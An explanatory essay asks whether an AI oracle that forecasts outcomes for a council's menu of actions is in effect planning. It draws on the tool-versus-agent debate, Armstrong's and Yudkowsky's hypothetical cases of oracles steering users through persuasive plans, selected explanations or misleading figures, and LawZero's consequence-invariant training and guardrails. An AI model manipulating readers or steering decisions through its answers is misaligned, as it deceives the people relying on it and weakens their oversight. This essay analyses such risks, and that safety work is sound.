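# Whether answering conditional questions over a menu of actions amounts to planning

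## Conditional questions, menus of actions and the meaning of planning

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only outputs are answers to questions. It cannot send an email, move money or run machinery, so people must carry out any action based on its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe the design as a way to restrain a potentially dangerous AI by allowing it only to answer questions. Some proposals also restrict the questions, allowing those about what is or will be the case but not those about what anyone should do.

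A town council might list every measure it could take against flooding, ask the oracle what would follow from each, and adopt the one with the best forecast. The oracle would have recommended nothing, and all its answers might be true, but forecasts favouring a different measure would have led the council to adopt that one instead. Some would say that the oracle has in effect planned for the town, and others that it made predictions and the council chose. Both views fit the same facts, so which is right depends largely on what "planning" means.

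### Conditional questions

A conditional question has the form "if we do A, what happens?" or "how likely is B if we do A?" In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) starts with the simple case, the probability of B given A, and then considers whole distributions of outcomes.

The word "if" can be read in two ways. Towns that build high levees are mostly towns that flood often, so someone who learned that a distant town had a high levee might reasonably expect more flooding there. A council deciding whether to build a levee needs to know the chance of flooding if it builds one, with the river and the rainfall as they are. Statisticians call the first case an observation and the second an intervention. An oracle that gave the observational answer could be entirely accurate and still lead the council to reject a levee that would reduce flooding.

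People want conditional answers because plain forecasts help little with decisions. An oracle asked only whether a town will flood in the next ten years has to average over the council's likely actions, when the council is trying to decide which action to take. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, argue for a predictor with no preferences about how the world unfolds. They would ask it questions about possible actions, such as whether a policy will cut carbon emissions, whether a drug will treat a lung disease and whether some action will harm people. This is attractive because people could get policy advice from a system that only predicts.

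Organisations have sought the same kind of advice from human forecasters. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) credits the economist Robin Hanson with the term "decision markets" for prediction markets in which experts forecast what will happen if some policy goes ahead.

A factual-only filter admits questions about what is or will be the case and rejects questions about what people should do. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest something close to this for public access to their system. Users could ask questions only in "fact mode", the register used in the training data only for known information, and could not ask about the behaviour of agents. This would block, for example, asking what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD, which is a request for instructions phrased as a factual question. Neither constraint would clearly stop a council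 from asking how likely a flood is if the town builds a levee.

### The flood example

In an invented example, a town has eight possible responses to flood risk. For each one, the council asks the oracle how likely the town is to avoid serious flooding over the next ten years if it adopts that response.

| Response | Reported ten-year chance of avoiding serious flooding |
|---|---|
| 1. Build a storage basin upstream | 0.62 |
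| 2. Raise the levee | 0.60 |
| 3. Widen the river channel | 0.59 |
| 4. Restore the wetland | 0.55 |
| 5. Install pumps and larger drains | 0.48 |
| 6. Put movable barriers at the bridge | 0.41 |
| 7. Clear debris from the river each year | 0.33 |
| 8. Change nothing | 0.20 |

The menu is the list of eight candidate actions the council asks about. A branch is one action on the menu together with the outcome the oracle reports for it, so the table holds eight branches. The best-branch rule is to take the action with the best reported outcome, which here is the storage basin.

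Boutilier calls the same habit the "max decision rule" in a decision maker who takes whatever option has the highest expected value given an expert's report. In his toy case, a mayor must hold a ceremony in either a park or a banquet hall. She asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, then books the park if it is below some threshold and the hall if it is above. The forecaster never has to mention the ceremony, but once the forecaster knows the mayor's threshold, stating a chance of rain is much the same as naming the venue.

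The forecasts are clearly useful to the town. If the council picked one of the eight responses at random, its chance of avoiding serious flooding would be about 0.47. The best-branch rule raises that to 0.62 if the reports are right. (The oracle would also answer 0.47 to the unconditional question if it thought the council equally likely to adopt each response.) But the top three figures are within 0.03 of each other, so a very small change in the oracle's reports would be enough to change which construction project the town chooses. Only a gross error could make "change nothing" rank first.

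Influence here means how far the action taken depends on the oracle's answers, and it can be counted in bits. Discretion means how far the oracle could change the action taken while its answers still pass as accurate. Heitzig does not object to influence, since people consult an oracle so that its answers will affect what they do, but sees the danger in the oracle's freedom to choose among several answers that would each be true once announced.

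None of this explains why the council should believe the figure of 0.62. The usual device for drawing honest figures out of a forecaster is a scoring rule, a formula that rewards a forecast by comparing it with what happened. A scoring rule is proper if honesty maximises the expected reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a common example, the negative of the squared error. Let *x* be 1 if the town avoids serious flooding and 0 if it does not, let *p* be the oracle's actual estimate and let *r* be the figure it reports. The score is −(*x* − *r*)², and its expected value works out as

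−*p*(1 − *p*) − (*p* − *r*)².

The report *r* appears only in the last term, which is zero when *r* equals *p* and lowers the score otherwise. If the actual estimate is 0.62, an honest report has an expected score of −0.2356. Inflating the report to 0.70 lowers the expected score to −0.2420.

The device is difficult to apply to a menu because once the town builds the basin, it can observe only how the basin performs, so the forecasts for the other seven responses can never be checked. Boutilier notes that this makes suitable incentives harder to design. His model avoids the problem by making every decision depend on one variable, such as the weather, that everyone observes whatever the mayor decides.

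### Five steps from a problem to a deed

Going from a problem to an action takes five steps: producing candidate actions, predicting their outcomes, rating those outcomes against a goal, selecting one action, and carrying it out. The first four make up planning. The textbook *Automated Planning and Acting*, by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, describes deliberation in similar terms. An agent that deliberates has to ask what will result if it performs an action, and which actions it should take to produce the effect it wants. A factual-only filter allows the first question but not the second.

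When the council writes the menu, the work divides as follows.

| Step | In the flood example | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Producing candidates | Listing the eight responses | The council |
| Predicting outcomes | Estimating the ten-year chance under each | The oracle |
| Rating outcomes against a goal | Counting a higher chance of avoiding serious flooding as better | The council, by its choice of what to ask |
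| Selecting | Taking the response with 0.62 | The council, by the best-branch rule |
| Carrying out | Building the basin | The council |

Although the oracle performs only one step in five, that count is a poor guide to whether "planning" is an exaggeration, because the steps differ greatly in how much work they leave to do.

Rating is the clearest case. The council cares about flooding and asked about flooding, so the oracle's number is already the rating, and nobody has to weigh anything afterwards. If the council had also asked about cost, displaced households and damage to fisheries, it would have received eight sets of outcomes. It would then have had to decide how many displaced households a tenth of a point of flood risk is worth, which the oracle's answers would not settle. How much judgment remains with the asker therefore depends heavily on how closely the question matches the goal.

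Selecting also takes little work once a council has committed itself to the best-branch rule, since it only has to find the largest of eight numbers. With the menu, the measure and the rule fixed, only the prediction can still vary. People who call the arrangement planning tend to rely on this fact, while their opponents point out that the council supplied the menu, the measure and the rule, and could withdraw any of them.

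A small change in wording can shift the work of comparing responses from the council to the oracle. "Which of these eight responses gives the best chance of avoiding serious flooding?" is a factual question, and a filter that looks only for the word "should" would admit it, but to answer it the oracle must compare the responses and name one. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss questions of this type for an oracle that may answer only from a fixed list. In one of their examples, the oracle names the research project on a list that is most likely to succeed. They suggest funding that project alongside another drawn at random, so that the answer can be judged against it. A council that receives one name also learns less than one that receives eight numbers, since it cannot see that the levee came within 0.02 of the basin.

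Public agencies divide the work similarly. A fact sheet from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2017) lists six steps for planning water projects: identify problems and opportunities, assess current conditions and forecast future ones, formulate alternative plans, evaluate them, compare them, and select one. GAO's *Evaluations of Flood Risk Management Projects Could Benefit from Increased Transparency* (2019) found that the Corps had followed this process in all eight of the flood-risk studies it reviewed. The Corps has since begun applying a framework called RAPID to such studies, according to a guidebook from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2026). Forecasting is essential to the six steps, but in ordinary speech the hydrologist who supplies the forecasts has contributed to the plan, not made it.

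The 2017 fact sheet adds that the steps usually recur and sometimes overlap. This can happen with the oracle too. If the storage basin ranks first, the council may ask the oracle about eight variants of it, then about eight variants of the best of those. The council still writes every menu, but each new menu depends on earlier answers, so the oracle also has a part in producing the candidates.

### Three separate questions

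Discussions of this arrangement often fail to distinguish three questions that can have different answers: whether the oracle is an agent, whether the oracle and reader together form a planner, and whether the arrangement is safer than an AI that acts. All three arise in the 2012 dispute between Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky over "tool" and "agent" AI, which includes *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*.

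Whether the oracle is an agent depends on facts about the oracle. Fornasiere and colleagues base agency on affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree. An oracle that can only display eight numbers has few affordances and may have a great deal of intelligence, so the open issue is goal-directedness, which the form of the council's question cannot settle. They illustrate goal-directedness with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier has no preference if it is trained in the standard way to match what it observes, but it does if training gives double weight to one category. Two oracles could likewise print the same table for the town even if only one of them had a preference. Finding that a system internally represents what would follow from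 each action does not help much either. *Before the Choice* (2026) argues that such a capacity may support reasoning from means to ends but is not sufficient for the goals, beliefs and desires that people usually associate with intentional agency.

In the flood example, the oracle and its reader together fairly plainly form a planner, since between them they perform all five steps. Current designs for non-agentic predictors likewise allow the whole system to plan. *AI Safety* (2026) describes one in which the predictor forecasts the consequences of possible actions, while a scaffold of ordinary code around it receives the goal, develops the plan and proposes actions. The town council has the scaffold's role. By this test, a council with a good almanac would also count as a planner, so calling the arrangement a planner tells us little until we know how much of the result the oracle's answers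 determined.

Safety needs its own argument, however the other two questions are answered. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) limits its safety case to misalignment arising inside the predictor, and leaves out deliberate misuse and harm from honest mistakes. Harm can also come from how the reader interprets a prediction. *2-Step Agent* (2026) simulates a decision maker who updates a belief on a prediction and then acts on that belief. In these simulations, one mistaken prior belief was enough to make decision support lead to worse outcomes than no support. Whether an oracle is safer than an acting AI also depends on which acting AI it is compared with. A controller that opens and shuts a single floodgate within fixed limits, without asking anyone, may well endanger a town less than an oracle whose answers determine where the basin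 goes.

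## The case that answering the whole menu is planning

People who say that the oracle has planned for the town often have in mind a short computer program from an email debate (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, were discussing whether a machine that only reports predictions could be safe.

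Karnofsky first proposed a two-line program that only answers conditional questions. One line gives a prediction function some data and a hypothetical action, and the other prints the prediction. Tallinn replied that the program would be unstable, because anyone could connect a trivial "master" program to it and get a powerful optimiser. He imagined a master program that repeatedly queried it to find which packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

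### The Google Maps loop

Five days later Karnofsky wrote out a longer program. He called it the "Google Maps AGI", because he pictured it working like a route finder for any goal at all. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least human ability across most intellectual tasks.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, quoted the program in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, and most later discussion starts from it. It runs as follows:

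1. Turn the user's request into a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a score.
2. Take an action from a list of all possible actions and predict its outcome.
3. Apply the utility function to the predicted outcome.
4. If the score beats the best score so far, store this action as the new leader.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list runs out, then report the leader and let the user explore its predicted consequences.

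The program reports the action *a* in *A* that maximises *U*(*P*(*a*, *D*)), where *A* is the list of actions, *D* the data, *P* the prediction function and *U* the utility function. It produces candidate actions, predicts their outcomes, rates those outcomes and selects an action, so it performs all four parts of planning and the user only has to carry out the action.

Producing the flood table takes only small changes to this procedure. Step 3 is unnecessary because the prediction is already the score. If a programmer deletes step 4 and prints each score as it arrives, the output is the table of eight figures. The council then does step 4 itself by making seven comparisons.

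A reader can make those seven comparisons in a few seconds, whereas forecasting ten years of weather, construction and maintenance under eight policies may be beyond any person. Karnofsky himself held that the prediction function was the only part of his program that had to exceed what people and computers could already do. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn named the same one. Supporters of the planning view conclude that the oracle does the difficult part of planning, and that leaving the easiest part to the reader changes very little.

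Tallinn also asked whether it would be trivial to make the program act by adding a loop that used the predictor to maximise an explicit goal. Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", since a machine that could only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person. He still defended the design, arguing that it would only report until somebody chose to connect it to something.

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users have strong reasons to connect a tool's answers directly to actions. If a person's checking takes half the time needed for a decision, better software can at most double the speed while that person remains involved. Branwen adds that route finders already direct traffic without steering any cars. People ask for routes so they can drive them, so drivers become "appendages" of the software, and their combined choices can make congestion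 worse.

### Action values and policies

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, has standard names for the parts of this arrangement. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. An action value, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and following some given policy from then on. Anyone who has the action values can get a policy from them at once:

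π(*s*) = the action *a* with the largest *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Textbooks call this the greedy policy. DeepMind's Atari-playing programs of the 2010s used it. A neural network produced one value for each joystick move, and the program made the move with the largest value, except for occasional random moves.

Suppose the town's reward is 1 if it gets through ten years without serious flooding and 0 otherwise. The figure of 0.62 for the storage basin is then an action value, where the policy followed afterwards is whatever the town would normally do once it has a basin. The best-branch rule is the greedy policy. By the policy improvement theorem, acting greedily on the accurate values of a policy does at least as well as that policy in every situation. A council that keeps asking and choosing the option with the highest figure will therefore tend to improve on its old habits, even if nobody draws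 up a plan.

This is probably the cleanest argument on the planning side, because it depends only on definitions. But it supports a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw from it. Each table covers only one situation, and a policy has to cover all of them, so the policy consists of the oracle's ability to fill in a table for any situation and the council's habit of choosing the action with the largest number. The definition also doesn't depend on where the values came from, so an almanac with the same eight figures would give the town the same policy.

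### Planners built from predictors

Engineers now build machines this way. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe a robot planner from Meta whose central component only predicts. They first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video. They then used under 62 hours of robot-arm video to train a second, smaller model to predict the next camera view from the current one and a proposed movement. It predicts a compressed representation of the view, which takes much less computation than predicting every pixel. The robot videos carried no rewards, task labels or record of whether an attempt had succeeded, and training penalised only prediction errors.

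To get the arm to do something, the researchers give the system a picture of the goal. A search program draws 800 candidate movements at random and asks the predictor what would follow from each. It scores every answer by its distance from the goal picture:

score(*a*) = ‖*P*(*a*) − *goal*‖, where lower is better.

The program keeps the best-scoring candidates, draws another 800 centred on them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm then makes the movement the search has selected, the camera takes a new picture, and the procedure starts again. Each movement takes 8,000 conditional predictions and 16 seconds. Picking up an object and placing it elsewhere takes 18 movements, or about 144,000 predictions in just under five minutes.

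In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the arm picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate human-operated robots directly, succeeded in 15% and 10% of trials, respectively. In one of the laboratories, Assran and colleagues also ran the same search method with a different predictor, Nvidia's video generator Cosmos.

| Task | Success with Cosmos as predictor | Success with V-JEPA 2 as predictor |
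|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 50% |

Most of the robot's skill seems to come from the predictor, as one would expect on the planning view. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Cosmos was so slow that the researchers gave it 80 candidates a round instead of 800, and each movement still took four minutes. For the pick-and-place tasks, people also supplied two intermediate pictures in addition to the goal, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. Planning without such pictures remains difficult, since the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. Even so, the researchers describe the result as "a world model capable of planning in the physical world", and they got it by taking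 a model that only predicts and adding a sampler, a distance measure and a rule for choosing among the candidates.

Software agents that work in text come closer to the town's arrangement. In the experiments of *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), one language model takes the council's role and proposes several actions, while a separate model takes the oracle's role and predicts what would follow from each. The first model then scores the predictions, and the program executes the action with the highest score. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) adds a threshold. If no predicted outcome scores well enough, the proposing model receives the reasons and writes a new menu. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) defines a text world model as a system that reports in text the state an action leads to, however it works inside. An oracle that answers conditional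 questions in words roughly fits that definition, so a programmer could put one into such an agent with little alteration.

### Text as a kind of action

All these systems contain a planner, but the predictor is only one component of it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), makes a version of the stronger claim that the oracle is an agent by itself. It describes an oracle that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions consist of text, although it has less control over events and a narrower channel for acting on them. It adds that even an oracle that aims only at accurate prediction could gain from influencing what happens. The same passage grants that high ability without agency is possible in theory.

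Other recent definitions are stricter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats the move from predicting an answer to selecting an intervention as the decisive step. In the town's case, the council takes that step by making the seven comparisons. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) requires a system to perceive, keep track of its state, decide, act and adapt to feedback in a continuing loop, and explicitly excludes single calls to a model.

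Much of the disagreement is about the word "persistent". An oracle that prints one table and is then switched off fails the loop test, even if the town follows the table exactly. Suppose instead that the council returns every spring, tells the oracle what the council built and how the river behaved, and asks again. Feedback now reaches the oracle and its answers change the river, which forms a loop through the council. We can reasonably say that this oracle takes part in a continuing process of control. It may still lack the goal-directedness of a full agent, because producing text does not give it a preference.

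### Search and explanation

Yudkowsky, in his reply, accepts that Karnofsky's program would plan, calls it a "planning Oracle", and asks what it would take to build it. He mainly objects that no real program can go through a list of all possible actions. Google Maps, for example, does not check every route between two towns.

A route finder might use A* search, which repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest value of

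cost so far + estimated cost of the rest.

If the estimate of the remaining travel time is never too high, A* finds the fastest route. When that takes too long, programmers can multiply the estimate by a weight greater than 1, which speeds up the search but means it may miss the fastest route. If the best possible route takes 50 minutes, a weight of 1.2 guarantees only that the program's route will take 60 minutes or less. Several routes may meet that limit, and the details of the code determine which one the user sees.

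The Rubik's Cube shows that perfect prediction does not remove the problem. Anyone can work out exactly where a sequence of turns will lead, but Yudkowsky notes that it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. He argues that the answer to an open-ended problem will depend on both the goal and the kinds of solution the search method can easily generate. Two planning oracles with the same goal and the same predictions could therefore recommend different plans.

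He makes a similar point about the last line of the program, which reports the winner. If a user asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it wants to move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of continuations. If an oracle proposes a DNA sequence that will produce a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein folds as promised. The program has to choose one short account from a vast number. To choose well, it must model the user, predict what they will believe after reading each account, and pick one on that basis. This is a second planning loop, in which the candidate actions are explanations.

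Yudkowsky gives an example, taken from a commenter, of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that death is certain and near, the patient despairs and commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The example works only if the oracle scores its replies by what happens after people read them. Yudkowsky did not say that any particular failure was certain. He also admitted that he had made little progress in specifying what is gained by requiring a human to approve an AI's suggestions, which is a large gap in an argument that approval adds little.

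### Plans selected for being attractive

Stuart Armstrong examined the same kind of design in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He imagines asking it for ways to prevent human suffering. Its list might begin with countless ways of killing everyone, then countless ways of lobotomising everyone, and never reach a plan anybody would want. Armstrong grants that the list would be useful, since users could see the misunderstanding and correct it.

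The list would be much harder to use if people could not tell from its entries what the plans would do. A real plan might consist of running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician. Readers would have to rely on the program's summary of what these steps would lead to, so the criteria for a good summary would matter as much as the goal of an AI that acts. People could not settle those criteria by comparing summaries, because they would not know the outcomes being summarized. Armstrong thinks they could make spot checks, but that these would be weak protection.

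His most original argument concerns plans that people have to carry out. Suppose a plan begins by killing a list of named people one at a time. An agent could start on it, but people would stop after the first few deaths, so the plan would fail. A program that searches for plans that succeed when people carry them out will discard this one and keep plans that people never want to stop, or do not want to stop until it is too late. The search therefore favours persuasive plans, even if nobody gives the program a goal of persuading.

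A commenter on the post pointed out that this depends on what the program scores. It may score what would happen if people carried out a plan, or what would happen if it showed them the plan. Being persuasive directly raises a plan's score only in the second case. Karnofsky's loop, as he wrote it, scores the action itself. Armstrong's filter applies when the "actions" are long projects for people to complete and the prediction includes whether they will give up halfway.

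In a later post, *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong pointed out that the AI is itself one of the resources available to its users. For almost any goal, the most effective plan might be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, or to get people to consult it constantly and do what it suggests. One commenter objected that Google Maps, when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give directions to Timbuktu. Another thought that a tool told to finish a limited task and stop would not create an agent that carried on. Armstrong answered that making a tool stop after giving a suggestion does not limit what it can suggest. He also conceded that he had shown the effect only in a toy case, and that finding out how far it generalised would be a much longer project.

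*Tools versus agents* also raises a less discussed worry. If the program can predict that people will never carry out certain plans, it can describe those plans in any way, since no outcome will contradict it. Armstrong suggests, only as a possibility, that a program could keep adjusting its list to the reaction it predicts until it reaches the only stable list, which contains a single irresistible plan. He concludes that a tool AI is only slightly safer than an agent and that an oracle would be more sensible to build, so he did not intend these objections as a case against every machine that answers questions.

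### When the reader writes the menu

Karnofsky's program searches through all possible actions and ranks them. If a council writes its own list of eight responses and asks the machine for a figure for each, the machine no longer searches or ranks. That change affects some of the objections much more than others.

| Objection | What it depends on | With the council's menu of eight |
|---|---|---|
| The search method shapes the answer | The machine looks for candidates | Falls away |
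| Good plans get lost in a long list | The machine writes the list | Falls away |
| Plans favour persuading people or giving the AI a larger role | The machine looks for plans that succeed | Falls away unless the council lists such a plan |
| Readers depend on a summary | Outcomes are too complicated to read in full | Survives in part |
| Nothing constrains reports about rejected plans | People carry out only one plan | Survives for seven of the eight |
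| Action values plus "take the largest" make a policy | There is a table and a rule for using it | Survives |

The objections about strange plans and hidden bids for power, which make a planning oracle sound most dangerous, no longer apply. The council wrote the menu, so it has already done the searching, and the most likely failure is that it never thought of a ninth response that would have been better. The objections that remain support the claim that the town's decisions come from a planning process in which the oracle does the hardest part, but they give little support to the claim that the oracle devises plans.

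How much of the summary problem remains depends on the form of the question. If the council asks "How likely is serious flooding if we build the basin?", the oracle has no choice about what to report. If the basin would also submerge a village upstream, the probability won't show that, but the council is responsible for the omission. The oracle has to choose which of many consequences to mention when the question is "What happens if we build the basin?", so Yudkowsky's point about selected explanations applies almost unchanged.

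Vague menu entries can leave some of the search to the oracle. "Restore the wetland" covers hundreds of possible projects, and the oracle cannot report 0.55 without assuming something about which one the town would choose. It is predicting if it assumes the project the town's engineers would probably design, but if it assumes the best project anyone could design, it has searched for that project and reported only its score. Wording such as "if we make the best use of the budget" would leave nearly all of the search to the oracle.

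Repeated menus have a similar effect. A council that keeps asking for variants of the winning option is following the robot planner's procedure by hand, and after ten rounds it may be considering a basin that no engineer would have drawn at the start.

The worry about rejected plans holds up best, and under the best-branch rule the town is less likely to test a response that the oracle underrates than one it overrates. Suppose the accurate figure for the levee is 0.60. If the oracle reports 0.70, the levee ranks first, the town builds it, and whether the streets flood over the next ten years provides at least some evidence about the report. If the oracle reports 0.50, the town builds the basin and never learns how the levee would have done.

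## The case that it is prediction and the asker does the choosing

Holden Karnofsky defended the prediction view while conceding much of what the planning camp says about the calculation. In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, part of which another user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he wrote that a tool and an agent can both begin by working out which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed body of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool shows the user the action, its likely intermediate outcomes, and other actions that would also score well.

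On this view, the final instruction, to execute the chosen action, makes a system an agent. Programmers who can separate calculation from execution can have the program display its results instead. IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could speak its answer or list its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky called it a "category error" to describe a program that only displays its results as wanting something. Such a program might misinterpret a question and put the wrong action first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick the user.

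The town's oracle does even less than this tool, because the council does the ranking. If Karnofsky is right about a program that names the best action, he should also be right about one that prints eight forecasts in the order of the questions.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the full critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, that getting the mathematics of a tool right isn't much easier than getting an agent right, although he didn't rule out some difference in safety. A commenter on the reposted extract noticed that the program might predict the effects of either carrying out an action or displaying it. The same ambiguity arose over Armstrong's plans.

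The definition also assumes that programmers know what each part of the program does. They generally don't know this about a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions. Anyone defending the prediction view today therefore has to explain how to train a predictor that has no incentive to influence what its readers do.

### Foresight without preference

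LawZero, a non-profit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing the most detailed attempt, a system called the Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as an AI that would explain the world from observations rather than act in it to imitate or please people. They wanted it to help scientists, check the actions that other AI systems propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

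The design builds on the three pillars of agency that Fornasiere and colleagues describe: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero wants to keep intelligence high and restrict the other two.

Restricting the actions available to the town's oracle is not enough, because its numbers still strongly influence what the town does if the council always follows the highest one. Removing the oracle's goal-directedness therefore matters more.

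Fornasiere and colleagues use the laws of physics to show that prediction does not require preference. Gravity pulls an apple down the same way whether the person asleep under the tree is good or bad. Someone who knows the laws can work out that the apple will hit the sleeper, but the laws do not favour that outcome. A flood model can likewise predict that a storage basin will keep streets dry, but the preference for dry streets over wet ones comes from the council.

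But a predictor can lose this neutrality. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but that developers can easily make it goal-directed through reinforcement learning, instruction tuning or the code they put around it.

### Training on who said what

LawZero completed a formal safety case for the predictor in 2026 and summarised it for the public in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The design starts with the training text. Much of that text is false. People write to persuade, sell, entertain and organise, so a model that learns to continue their text also learns how people pursue goals through language.

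Before training, software puts every record into one of two forms. Direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of computer programs become factual statements. Everything else becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society has stated that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The predictor learns that the society said this, not that the Earth accelerates upward. If a construction firm's brochure promised that a levee would last a century, the predictor would learn only that the firm had made the promise.

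That leaves open whether the levee will last. When a source makes a claim, the training procedure has to include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for why the source made it. A component called the Explainer proposes other explanations, such as the firm's wish to win the contract, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, flooding the internet with "the Earth is flat" would make an ordinary model more likely to say so, but would teach this predictor more about the people who say it.

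The training target is what statisticians call a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad initial assumptions and updating them on the data. If *P*₀ stands for the initial assumptions, *D* for the data, *x* for the situation in the question and *y* for the event, the target answer is

*P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*).

In the first row of the flood table, *x* is the council building the basin and *y* is ten years without serious flooding. The training loss, a measure of error, reaches zero only when every answer matches its target. Nothing in the formula represents what anyone wants to happen.

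### Consequence-invariant training

A training process could have an accurate target and still reward something else. LawZero therefore requires consequence-invariant training, in which no signal rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause once people use them. This rule also covers choosing which saved version of the predictor to keep.

Suppose the town builds the basin and its streets stay dry. LawZero could add the rainfall and river levels to later training data as ordinary observations, but it could not choose which version of the predictor to keep based on whether the towns that consulted it had flooded less. Selecting on that basis would favour any version that got councils to act in ways that reduced flooding, including one that did so with misleading figures.

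The predictor can still learn about consequences under the rule. LawZero can train it on questions about what would follow from an action, including publishing a forecast, as long as the training signal depends only on whether the answer matches the target.

The safety case also gives a mathematical version of the rule. Let σ be any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves both the past and the initial probabilities unchanged. A predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if

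*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every such rearrangement. The researchers illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. Its chance of moving right equals whatever chance the predictor announces, as long as the announcement is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every announcement in that range is accurate, so a predictor could bring the marker to +10 without ever being wrong. It would announce 0.75 whenever the marker was below +10 and 0.25 whenever it was above.

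Swapping left and right leaves this setup unchanged, so an invariant predictor that announces 0.75 at +5 must announce 0.25 at −5. Steering towards +10 would require 0.75 at both places, which an invariant predictor cannot do. It could still steer the marker towards zero, because that pattern is also unchanged by the swap. The rule's protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which the researchers do not work out. A levee is not the mirror image of a basin, so the formal rule probably constrains the flood table much less than it constrains the marker.

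### What this means for a menu

The plainer requirement is that training must ignore results. Suppose the oracle's makers own land behind the proposed levee and the mayor has promised voters a wetland. Neither fact changes the training target, so a predictor that reached that target would still report the flood table's figures of 0.60 for the levee and 0.55 for the wetland. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the predictor, and every update to it, must stay the same whatever utility function anyone applies to the effects of its predictions.

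A conservation trust that owned the whole valley and wanted the river to flood could use the same table of eight figures to choose "change nothing", which has a 0.20 chance of avoiding a flood. This is perhaps the best reason to say that the oracle has not planned, because a plan needs a goal and here the goal comes from the reader.

People can still influence the figures indirectly. The mayor can choose the wording and background information in *x*. The makers choose the data and initial assumptions, and could in principle pick them so that honest updating favours the levee. The safety case excludes such deliberate manipulation, so a council that distrusts the makers would have to examine their choices separately.

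### The scaffold and the guardrail

A town would not receive the predictor's answers directly. The scaffold puts the questions and decides what to release. Part of it is a guardrail that uses the predictor to check the likely effect of releasing each answer. People choose a harmful event *H* in advance, and the guardrail compares its log-odds with and without the release:

increase = log-odds of *H* if released − log-odds of *H* if withheld.

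The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the increase in log-odds reaches a threshold, the system gives no prediction. Suppose *H* is the loss of a village upstream, and publishing the basin's figure would raise the probability of *H* from 1.0% to 1.2%. The log-odds would rise by about 0.18, so the guardrail would withhold the figure under a threshold of 0.1 and release it under a threshold of 0.5.

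The guardrail is designed to respond to consequences. This does not contradict consequence-invariant training, because people write the guardrail's criterion openly and the predictor's training never uses the guardrail's verdicts as a reward for good results. But if the guardrail withholds the basin's figure, the best-branch rule will select the levee, and whoever defined *H* and set the threshold will have strongly influenced the council's choice.

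The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which a town with a 0.20 chance of avoiding serious flooding if it does nothing has good reason to doubt. The researchers accept that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis.

### The safety bound

The main theorem limits the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a limit set by the designers. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

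chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If a vast number of untrained predictors with random settings were sorted into bands of nearly equal loss, R_shell would be the share of dangerous predictors in the band where that share is highest. C_bad is an upper limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous share in any band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

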